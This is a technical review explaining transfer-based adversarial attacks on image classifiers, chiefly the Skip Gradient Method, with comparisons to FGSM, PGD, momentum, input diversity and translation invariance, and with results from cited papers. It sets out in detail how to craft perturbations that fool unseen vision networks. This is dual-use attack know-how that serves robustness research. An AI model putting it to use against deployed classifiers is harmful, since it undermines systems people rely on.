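# The Skip Gradient Method and intermediate-level attacks: how they work and why they make adversarial examples transfer

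## Transfer attacks, gradients and residual networks

The Skip Gradient Method and intermediate-level attacks are techniques for making adversarial examples that fool neural networks other than the one used to compute them. An adversarial example is an input, nearly always a photograph in this literature, that someone has changed very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it after labelling the original correctly. The two pictures usually look the same to a person. The change has to be chosen carefully. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

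Separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recount earlier experiments in which one adversarial example fooled classifiers with different architectures, or classifiers trained on different subsets of the data. An attacker can therefore try to fool a network without knowing its inner workings. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while in the black-box setting the attacker has neither. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort black-box attacks into those that use the output scores of the target model (the victim), those that use only its output labels, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the image without querying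 the target. A transfer attacker computes the example on a source model (also called the surrogate or substitute), to which they have white-box access, and then shows it to the target. Transferability is how often the example fools the target. Most of the experiments below are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

The attacker also has a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, so the altered image $x_{adv}$ must satisfy $\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Pixel values range from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, so a budget of 16 on the first scale is 16/255, or about 0.063, on the second. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets no larger than 16 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A budget of 16 has since become the usual setting for transfer experiments on ImageNet, a large collection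 of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### One step and many steps

An attacker with gradients can treat the problem as maximisation. The quantity to raise is the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network f assigns to the correct class y. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

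$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient component because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value i and $\delta_i$ is the change there, the loss close to x rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can be anywhere from −ε to ε, whatever the other changes are, so the best choice is +ε wherever $g_i$ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, however small the gradient. If the n components have average magnitude m, the total gain is about εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

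Two consequences matter later. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant does nothing to the attack, and a method that edits the gradient changes a sign step only where it flips a sign. (With a budget on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the sizes would count.)

For logistic regression the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network it rests on a straight-line approximation that worsens with distance from x. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a small step size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

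$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\big\}$$

The clipping pulls each pixel back to within ε of its original value and inside the legal range. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), which most later papers call I-FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update but starts from random points inside the budget. For this kind of budget, its projection back into the allowed region is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping. PGD also permits steps larger than ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Under a budget of 16, for example, ten steps of size 2 will push many pixels to the limit.

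To find out how hard this maximisation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at maxima that had nearly the same loss but lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. The study was about defence, but if the same holds for larger networks, a great many different perturbations give the source model nearly the same loss, and nothing in the attack favours those that also fool other networks.

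### The gap between source and target

In *Skip Connections Matter*, the paper that introduced the Skip Gradient Method, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between an attack's success on the network used to create it and its success on another network. They ran ten-step PGD on ResNet-152 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The resulting examples fooled ResNet-152 99.9% of the time and Inception-v3, which has a different design, 26.6% of the time.

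FGSM, a one-step attack, had a success rate of 71.5% on the source model, ResNet-152, and 25.7% on the target, Inception-v3. Nine more gradient computations raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on the source but by less than one point on the target.

In an earlier experiment, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that extra steps made transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, they attacked Inception-v3 with I-FGSM and raised the number of steps from one to ten. Success on Inception-v3 rose to 100%, but success on other networks fell. One-step examples fooled a ResNet-152 25.3% of the time, compared with 16.2% for ten-step examples. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern with ResNet-50 as the source. Going from FGSM to I-FGSM raises success on the source from 49.2% to 99.6% and lowers success on Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 17.7%.

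This is usually called overfitting to the source model. Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the source model as the training data and transferability as generalisation. On this account, FGSM underfits because its linear approximation is too crude to fool even the source reliably. I-FGSM greedily climbs to the nearest local maximum. Different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and some of those maxima lie in small regions that exist only in the source.

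The analogy describes the falling curves well, though it is less clear that it explains them, and the curves do not always fall. When Dong and colleagues used Inception-v4 as the source, the iterated attack did slightly better than FGSM on Inception-v3, 35.8% against 32.7%. PGD from ResNet-152 beat FGSM by 14 points on DenseNet-201, which is also built around skip connections. Some of what the later steps exploit seems to be shared by related architectures rather than specific to one set of weights.

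By 2020 there were three standard remedies, and nearly every later paper compares itself with them or builds on them:

- Momentum (MI), from Dong and colleagues, replaces the current gradient with a running sum, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x \ell / \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, normally with μ = 1, so that one odd gradient cannot turn the search aside.
- Diverse inputs (DI), from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, with a set probability at each step.
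- Translation invariance (TI), from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image.

Wu and colleagues ran all the attacks with ResNet-152 as the source model, under the conditions already described. FGSM takes one step and the others take ten. The figures are success rates in per cent.

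| Attack | ResNet-152 (source) | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 25.7 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 26.6 |
| TI | 99.7 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 38.0 |
| MI | 99.8 | 75.8 | 65.4 | 50.2 |
| DI | 99.9 | 77.8 | 74.0 | 54.0 |

Momentum and diverse inputs roughly double PGD's success on Inception-v3 and barely reduce it on the source model, so a perturbation can fit the source perfectly and still transfer. It is less clear why these methods help. Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier steps escape poor maxima, but they also note that such steps produce perturbations with a greater Euclidean length, which may itself improve transfer.

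The ranking also depends on the target and source models. TI looks weakest of the three here, but its designers aimed it at defended networks. Against an Inception-v3 hardened by ensemble adversarial training (training on adversarial examples taken from several models), TI reached 45.4%, compared with 28.5% for DI and 24.2% for MI. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI's resizing hurts transfer when the source model is robustly trained.

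Such figures can't always be compared directly between papers. Some papers report a success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Others report the accuracy that the target keeps under attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy, so its figure of 45.1% for a momentum attack on a CIFAR-10 network means a success rate of 54.9%. Papers also choose their images differently. Wu and colleagues kept only photographs that all their source models had classified correctly. Those models include the ResNets and DenseNets but not VGG19 or Inception-v3, so these two networks might make some of the errors in the last two columns even without an attack. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only images that every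 tested network classified correctly.

### Inside the gradient

MI, DI and TI all treat the source model as a single unit that takes in an image and returns a gradient. To go further, an attacker has to look at how the network produces that gradient.

A network is a chain of layers, each computing $z_k = f_k(z_{k-1})$ from the output of the one before, with $z_0 = x$. On the forward pass the image travels up the chain to a prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then a product of one factor per layer:

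$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_d}\,\frac{\partial z_d}{\partial z_{d-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product one layer at a time, from the loss back to the pixels. An attacker who owns the source model can change any factor in this backward pass without affecting the forward pass or the predictions. The result is no longer the true gradient of any particular function, but the attack can still use it because it needs only a useful sign for each pixel.

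Most image networks place a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, after many of their layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by this derivative, so no gradient passes through a unit whose input was negative, even if a tiny change to the image would have made that input positive. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) argues that this truncation weakens the connection between the input gradient and the loss.

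Residual networks add a second route. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had found that a plain 34-layer network did worse on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one, with 28.5% error against 27.9%, and that the deeper network was worse even on its own training data. Their cure was to build the network from blocks of the form

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + F(z_i)$$

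where F, the residual module, is a stack of two or three convolutional layers, and the skip connection carries the input $z_i$ unchanged to the addition. With skip connections the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%.

The derivative of such a block is $1 + \partial F/\partial z_i$, where 1 is the identity matrix. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* that the gradient at any block therefore splits into a part that arrives directly from the deeper layers and a part that has passed through weights. For three blocks in a row, the derivative is $(1 + F_3')(1 + F_2')(1 + F_1')$, which expands into eight terms, one for each path the gradient can take through either the skip connection or the residual module at each block. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks and so about $10^{15}$ such paths, only one of which avoids every residual module. This algebra is slightly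 idealised. In the original design, a ReLU follows each addition, and a few blocks change the size of their input and so cannot pass it on unchanged.

Each block passes a set of feature maps to the next. A convolutional layer slides many small learned filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the longest stage of ResNet-152, each block outputs 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 numbers. Cutting the network at an intermediate layer gives a lower part h and an upper part g, with $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The attack's effect at the cut is the feature perturbation $h(x_{adv}) - h(x)$.

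An attacker can therefore keep the usual loss and change the backward pass, so that the attack follows a different gradient. Alternatively, they can keep backpropagation as it is and change the objective, so that the attack enlarges a disturbance in the feature maps instead of the loss at the output. The review by Wang and colleagues divides transfer attacks into six classes, and places the first method under "model-related" attacks and the second under "advanced objective" functions.

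The earlier attacks changed the objective. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues published TAP, which pushes the adversarial image away from the original at all layers at once. In 2019, Huang and colleagues followed with the Intermediate Level Attack, which takes a finished adversarial example and enlarges its feature perturbation at one chosen layer. Two methods from 2020 changed the backward pass. Wu and colleagues introduced the Skip Gradient Method, which shrinks the gradient each time it crosses a residual module. That December, *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* proposed running the forward pass as normal and the backward pass as if the network had no ReLUs.

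## How the Skip Gradient Method reweights the backward pass

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) modifies an ordinary attack by multiplying the gradient by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time it passes backward through a residual module. The gradient through the skip connection is not scaled. The rest of the attack, including the loss, step size, budget and forward pass, is unchanged.

### Paths and their weights

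Write $F_k'$ for the derivative of the k-th residual module at its current input. For three blocks in a row, the product $(1 + F_3')(1 + F_2')(1 + F_1')$ multiplies out to eight terms, one for each path:

$$1 + (F_1' + F_2' + F_3') + (F_2'F_1' + F_3'F_1' + F_3'F_2') + F_3'F_2'F_1'$$

The term $F_3'F_1'$, for instance, belongs to gradient that goes through the third module, skips the second and goes through the first. SGM puts γ in front of every $F'$, and the same expansion becomes

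$$1 + \gamma(F_1' + F_2' + F_3') + \gamma^2(F_2'F_1' + F_3'F_1' + F_3'F_2') + \gamma^3 F_3'F_2'F_1'$$

A path that crosses k modules therefore has weight $\gamma^k$. For a network with L blocks, Wu and colleagues put the edited gradient into the usual sign step:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}(1 + \gamma F_L')\cdots(1 + \gamma F_1')\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}\Big)\Big\}$$

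The last factor covers whatever layers come before the first block. Setting γ = 1 gives back the ordinary attack.

A path's weight depends only on how many modules it crosses, so a path through the first module alone has the same weight as a path through the last module alone. Wu and colleagues say the decay is stronger in lower layers because the reductions accumulate on the way down, which holds for gradient that has already crossed modules higher up.

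This can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose every z is a single number, the three modules have slopes 0.5, −1.2 and 2, and the loss rises one for one with $z_3$. The ordinary gradient is 1.5 × (−0.2) × 3 = −0.9. With γ = 0.5, the slopes shrink to 0.25, −0.6 and 1, and the gradient becomes 1.25 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so an ordinary sign step lowers the input while the SGM step raises it.

| Modules crossed | Number of paths | Ordinary contribution | Weight at γ = 0.5 | SGM contribution |
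|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.125 | −0.15 |
| Total | 8 | −0.9 | | 1.0 |

The longer paths make the ordinary gradient negative, but the decay shrinks their contributions until the shorter paths outweigh them. The resulting SGM step is wrong for the source model, where the true slope is −0.9 and a small increase in the input lowers the loss. SGM is therefore not a better estimate of the gradient, and any advantage it has must have another explanation.

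When each block passes on a single number, the gradient's sign can reverse only if a module has a slope below −1, as the second one does here. Real blocks pass on thousands of numbers, and each component of the gradient combines contributions from many channels. So a component's sign can flip wherever the modules' total contribution opposes the skip connection's and is larger than it at full strength but smaller after the decay.

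*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced the idea of treating a residual network as a collection of paths. Veit et al. measured how much gradient arrives along single paths in a trained network with 54 residual modules. For each path, they sent the gradient through the module in k randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connection in all the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. Most paths cross about half of the modules, but nearly all the gradient came from the 0.45% of paths that cross between 5 and 17.

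So short paths already dominate without SGM, and the decay factor makes them dominate more. If each module shrinks the gradient by the same proportion, the figures of Veit and colleagues imply that the typical contributing path would fall from about 11 modules to about 6 with γ = 0.5, and to about 3 with γ = 0.2. This estimate is rough because it ignores paths that cancel each other out, as in the example above.

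### Implementation

SGM needs no retraining and no extra passes through the network. Each step still costs one forward and one backward pass, plus some multiplications that take negligible time. One way to get the effect is to rewrite the output of each block as

$$z + \gamma F(z) + (1 - \gamma)\,\bar{F}(z)$$

where $\bar{F}(z)$ has the same value as $F(z)$ but the software treats it as a constant when it computes derivatives. The sum still equals $z + F(z)$, while its derivative is $1 + \gamma F'$.

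In their released code, Wu and colleagues rescale the gradient with small functions attached to the network's ReLUs. ReLUs are convenient because they sit inside the residual modules but not on the skip connections. Each module in ResNet-152 contains two ReLUs, so the gradient has to be multiplied by √γ at each one for a total factor of γ. The ReLU after each addition lies on every path, so scaling there would multiply the whole gradient by the same constant, which has no effect on a step that uses only the gradient's sign. Where a block changes the size of its input, a convolution replaces the plain skip connection, and the code does not rescale the gradient through that convolution.

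Applying the method to DenseNets requires a slightly looser definition of a residual module. A DenseNet layer appends its output to its input as extra channels instead of adding the two, so every later layer in the same dense block receives both. Because the layer still passes its input on unchanged, there are again short and long paths. The code scales the gradient in all the dense blocks.

When Wu and colleagues reran this code against VGG19, SGM succeeded 81.0% of the time from ResNet-152 and 82.6% from DenseNet-201, close to the 79.9% and 82.7% in their paper. The two example commands in the instructions reverse the paper's settings, pairing γ = 0.2 with DenseNet-201 and γ = 0.5 with ResNet-152, so running them unchanged won't replicate the paper's setup.

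### From ResNet-18 to eight source models

The method grew out of an experiment on ResNet-18, a small residual network with eight blocks. Wu and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the basic iterative method under a perturbation budget of 16/255. At each of the last three blocks, they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module, then tested the resulting images on VGG19. Skipping the last two modules raised the success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. Sending the gradient through all three modules gave the lowest success rate on both ResNet-18 and VGG19.

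In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, a longer version of the study, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note that attacks succeed less often when all the gradient flows through the skip connections, because too little information about the input is left. The decay factor is a compromise that weakens the long paths without removing them.

Wu and colleagues then compared PGD with and without the decay on eight source models, using Inception-v3 as the target. They kept the budget at 16/255, took ten steps of size 2/255 and set γ to 0.5 throughout. The table gives the success rates in per cent and the number of residual blocks (dense layers for the DenseNets) in each source model.

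| Source model | Blocks or dense layers | PGD | SGM, γ = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2 | 28.9 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4 | 43.4 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.7 | 57.4 | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.9 | 60.5 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.0 | 65.5 | 29.5 |

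Transfer improved for every source model, and the gains are far larger than the variation across five runs, which had a standard deviation below one point. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would change with other networks. Within each row, though, only γ changes, while the network and photographs stay the same, so the gains are good evidence that the reweighting itself improves transfer.

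### Comparison and combination with other attacks

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues kept γ = 0.5 for DenseNets but lowered it to 0.2 for ResNets. That change alone raised ResNet-152's success rate on Inception-v3 from 44.8% to 57.2%, which is why the paper reports two SGM figures for this pair. With γ = 0.2, SGM from ResNet-152 also reached 79.9% on VGG19 and 81.6% on DenseNet-201. It beat momentum (MI), diverse inputs (DI) and translation invariance (TI) on all three targets.

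DenseNet-201 was the best source model overall. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of ten-step attacks that used it as the source, alone and in combination. SENet-154 has extra layers that adjust the strength of each channel, and Inception-ResNet-v2 combines Inception's parallel branches with skip connections.

| Attack from DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
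|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.6 | 59.8 | 39.8 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| TI | 54.9 | 50.6 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| MI | 75.1 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| DI | 78.1 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| SGM | 82.7 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| MI + SGM | 87.1 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DI + SGM | 90.4 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 69.2 |
| MI + DI | 87.2 | 87.3 | 79.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 71.1 |
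| MI + DI + SGM | 93.0 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

SGM is the most successful single method on every target. It raises the success rate by 25 to 32 percentage points when added to PGD, by 12 to 22 when added to either MI or DI, and by 6 to 10 when added to both. The gains shrink partly because stronger attacks leave fewer failures to remove, and probably also because the methods overlap. On Inception-v3, SGM removes 46% of PGD's failures and 39% of those that remain after MI and DI are combined. On ResNet-152, it removes about half of the failures that remain after MI and DI are combined.

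SGM is not always the best method to add to a combination. MI + SGM beats MI + DI by about five points on Inception-v3 but loses to it by about five on Inception-v4, a network of the same family. An attacker who can use all three methods has little reason to choose between them, since they change different parts of the attack.

Larger perturbations could explain part of a method's advantage, as Dong and colleagues suspected of momentum. Even under the same budget, one attack can push many more pixels to the limit than another. Wu and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale, as 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI. SGM's perturbations are about a fifth larger than PGD's, so size may contribute to its advantage. But they transfer better than MI's, which are much larger, so size can't explain most of the gain.

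Attacking several source models at once is another way to avoid overfitting to any one of them. Wu and colleagues used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together, with a separate γ for each. Plain PGD on these three networks fooled Inception-v3 66.0% of the time, DI raised this to 87.5%, and DI with SGM reached 93.1%. SGM alone did about as well as DI.

Attacks have improved considerably since 2020, and SGM still strengthens them. Wang, Mo and colleagues combined it with 35 attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source, SENet-154 as the target and γ = 0.6, SGM raised PGD's success rate from 17.8% to 37.9%. It raised SIA, which applies a different transformation to each part of the image, from 57.2% to 72.4%, and MFAA, which attacks features at several layers, from 67.9% to 77.9%. Another method, which changes the backward pass by masking unimportant parameters, raised PGD only to 21.2%.

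### One-step attacks and the source model itself

SGM helps much less when the attack takes only a single step. Wu and colleagues added the decay to FGSM, using γ = 0.5 for ResNet-152 and 0.7 for DenseNet-201, and gained between one and nine points on other networks. One-step TI did better than one-step SGM on VGG19, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 when ResNet-152 was the source network.

With γ fixed at 0.5, SGM's success rate when transferring from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rose from 29.4% with one step to 44.8% with ten. With ordinary gradients, the nine extra steps added less than one percentage point. So most of SGM's benefit appears during iteration, when an ordinary attack mainly improves its fit to the source model. The decay seems to change the attack's path so that later steps remain useful against other networks.

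SGM also makes one-step attacks stronger on the source model, even though FGSM already uses that model's true gradient. With a budget of 16/255, the success rate on the source rose from 71.5% to 76.9% for ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% for DenseNet-201. Wu and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 64 on the 0–255 scale, and SGM did better except at budgets below 2.

The exception makes sense because the true gradient's sign is the best choice for a tiny step, where editing it can only do harm, but a poor guide over a longer distance. FGSM's success on the source fell as the budget grew from 4 to 16, and the decay also helped most in this range. Wu and colleagues suggest that the skip gradient is more reliable over such distances because it carries more low-level information. Whatever the reason, part of the one-step gain comes from picking a better direction for a long step, independent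 of any difference between source and target.

With ten steps, PGD fools the source model, ResNet-152, 99.91% of the time, and SGM fools it 99.87% of the time. The edited gradient therefore still leads to perturbations that almost always fool the source, even though individual steps may go against the true gradient at many pixels.

### Choosing the decay factor

Wu and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 against VGG19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3. On DenseNets, success rose as γ fell to about 0.5 and then declined. On ResNets, it kept rising until γ reached about 0.2.

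Very strong decay hurts the attack because the modules hold most of what the network has learned. If γ were 0, the gradient would pass back unchanged through each run of equal-sized blocks, so it would not reflect how the early features in those blocks affect the later ones. In a ResNet, only the layers before the first block, the few convolutions on size-changing skip connections and the layers after the last block would still shape the gradient. It would then contain too little information to identify which pixels matter for the class.

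It is less clear why ResNets tolerate stronger decay than DenseNets. Wu and colleagues argue that ResNets need a heavier penalty on the modules to bring out the skip gradients, but this mostly restates the finding. The best γ does not seem to depend on the number of blocks, even though every extra module on a path multiplies the gradient by γ again. Wang, Mo and colleagues found the best value for ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, to be around 0.2, the same as for ResNet-152, which has 50.

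A transfer attacker can't tune γ on the target but can tune it on a stand-in network, because the best value depends mainly on the source model and is about the same for different targets. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the source model is DenseNet-201 and the target, unknown to the attacker, is SENet-154. The attacker tunes γ by attacking VGG19 and finds that the best value is 0.5, which is also the best value against SENet-154. Wu and colleagues chose γ for their ensemble attack in the same way, using DenseNet-201 as the stand-in target for the two ResNets and ResNet-152 as the stand-in for DenseNet-201.

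The choice of γ matters quite a lot for ResNets. From ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, SGM beats both DI and MI with γ = 0.2 but falls behind both with γ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues ran the rival attacks with the settings from their original papers but tuned γ on three of the targets that appear in the main comparison, which gives SGM some advantage. The advantage is probably small, because tuning on a stand-in network would have led to much the same γ, but the narrow leads over DI from ResNet-152 (1.4 points on Inception-v4, for example) deserve some caution. The gains over PGD are too large for this advantage to matter.

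A cruder option is to fix γ instead of tuning it. Wang, Mo and colleagues used 0.6 for all individual source models, as a compromise between ResNets and other architectures, and 0.8 for ensembles.

### Skip connections or architecture?

Wu and colleagues concluded more broadly from the eight-source study that the more skip connections a network has, the more transferable the examples computed on it. They compared networks within three groups, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have modules with two convolutional layers, the larger ResNets have modules with three, and DenseNets connect their layers differently. Within each group, SGM's success rises with network size. It is highest among the eight sources on DenseNet-201, which by their count has about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152.

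The ordering does not hold across groups. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have 16 blocks each, yet SGM reaches 43.4% from ResNet-34 and 36.7% from ResNet-50. ResNet-34 also beats ResNet-101, which has twice as many blocks. The design of the module evidently matters at least as much as the number of skip connections around it. The gain from SGM also levels off at the upper end, with DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 both gaining about 29.5 points.

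PGD does equally well from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and equally well from DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, so the trend within groups comes mostly from SGM. This also weakens the claim, because ordinary attacks like PGD should benefit too if skip connections by themselves made examples transferable. A fixed γ of 0.5 changes a deep network more than a shallow one, because a path can cross more modules. The study therefore varied the number of skip connections together with the strength of the intervention, depth and accuracy.

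Changing the target can reverse the trend. Wu and colleagues report that the baseline attacks succeed markedly less often on VGG19 as the source grows from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. They suspect that shallow sources suit shallow targets and deep sources suit deep ones. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), by a different group, Wu, Zhu and colleagues, reports the same pattern. Their five-step attack on VGG13 succeeded 58.0% of the time from ResNet-18 and 41.6% from ResNet-101. On DenseNet-161, it succeeded 35.8% of the time from ResNet-18 and 43.2% from ResNet-101. They also found that attacks from larger source models generally transferred less well to VGG19, and they advised attackers not to use deep source models.

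If the claim is right, networks without skip connections should be poor sources, but the evidence conflicts. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models. VGG16 and VGG19, which have no skip connections, were the best sources for every attack they tried. Examples from most of the other networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, transferred well only within their own family. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their attack from VGG13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time, compared with 58.7% in the other direction.

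Two differences between the studies might explain this. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used a budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale, while Su and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, equivalent to about 26 to 77. Wu, Zhu and colleagues also used VGG networks with batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each channel within a steady range during training. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) finds that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but that a small perturbation can easily change. ResNets and DenseNets normally have batch normalisation too, so they differ from the original VGGs in both batch normalisation and skip connections.

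A fair test would train networks that differ only in their skip connections and attack each with its own best γ. None of these studies did that. They support a narrower claim, that weakening the gradient through the residual modules of a network with skip connections makes the resulting examples transfer better. Even the skip connections may not be essential, since Wang, Mo and colleagues later obtained gains from Inception-v3, which has parallel branches of different lengths but no skip connections.

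## Gradient decay in transformers and networks without skip connections

The gains from Inception-v3 come from a broader version of SGM, which Wang, Mo and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and later revised. They regard a skip connection as one way of giving the gradient a short path. In their view, an attacker can weaken the gradient along the longer paths in any network whose paths differ in length, even one without skip connections.

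### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 gives 196 tokens. Each block of the network then updates the tokens twice. An attention module lets every token take in information from the others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small stack of ordinary layers, processes each token separately. Both are residual modules with their own skip connections. If A is the attention module and M is the MLP, a block computes

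$$u = z + A(z), \qquad z_{next} = u + M(u)$$

The derivative of the block is $(1 + M')(1 + A')$. SGM puts γ in front of both module derivatives, and the product expands into four terms:

$$1 + \gamma A' + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'A'$$

The algebra is the same as for two residual blocks in a row. ViT-B, the base-sized model in most of these experiments, has 12 blocks, and therefore 24 residual modules and about 17 million paths.

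Wang, Mo and colleagues repeated their ResNet-18 path experiment on the last two residual modules of ViT-B. Having the gradient bypass both the attention module and the MLP raised the success rate on VGG19 by 2.32 percentage points. Bypassing only the attention module helped more than bypassing only the MLP. They suspect that attention picks up features specific to the source model.

The MLP-Mixer has nearly the same layout as a ViT, but it replaces attention with an MLP that mixes information across patches. SGM therefore applies to it without changes. With a Mixer as the source model, adding SGM to the diverse-inputs attack (DI) raised the success rate by 10.42 points on ConViT-B, a transformer, and by 7.30 points on VGG16.

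### Parallel branches

A typical block in Inception-v3 sends its input through four parallel branches and joins their outputs. One branch has a single convolutional layer, one has a pooling step followed by a convolutional layer, and the other two have two and three convolutional layers. Each branch fills its own channels of the output, so the gradient at the block's input is the sum of what comes back through the four branches. SGM multiplies the gradient by γ at every layer with learned parameters. Pooling has none, so it adds no factor. If $P_1'$ to $P_4'$ are the derivatives of the branches in the order above, the sum becomes

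$$\gamma P_1' + \gamma P_2' + \gamma^2 P_3' + \gamma^3 P_4'$$

With γ = 0.6, the weights are 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. Only their ratios matter, because a sign step ignores any shared factor. Compared with each of the two shortest branches, the two-layer branch has 0.6 times the weight and the three-layer branch has 0.36 times the weight.

The general rule of Wang, Mo and colleagues is that gradient from shorter paths should dominate gradient from longer ones, but they measure path length differently in different networks. A residual module in ResNet-50 contains three convolutional layers and gets one factor of γ, while an Inception branch with three convolutional layers gets three factors. The same γ therefore decays the gradient much more strongly in some networks than in others.

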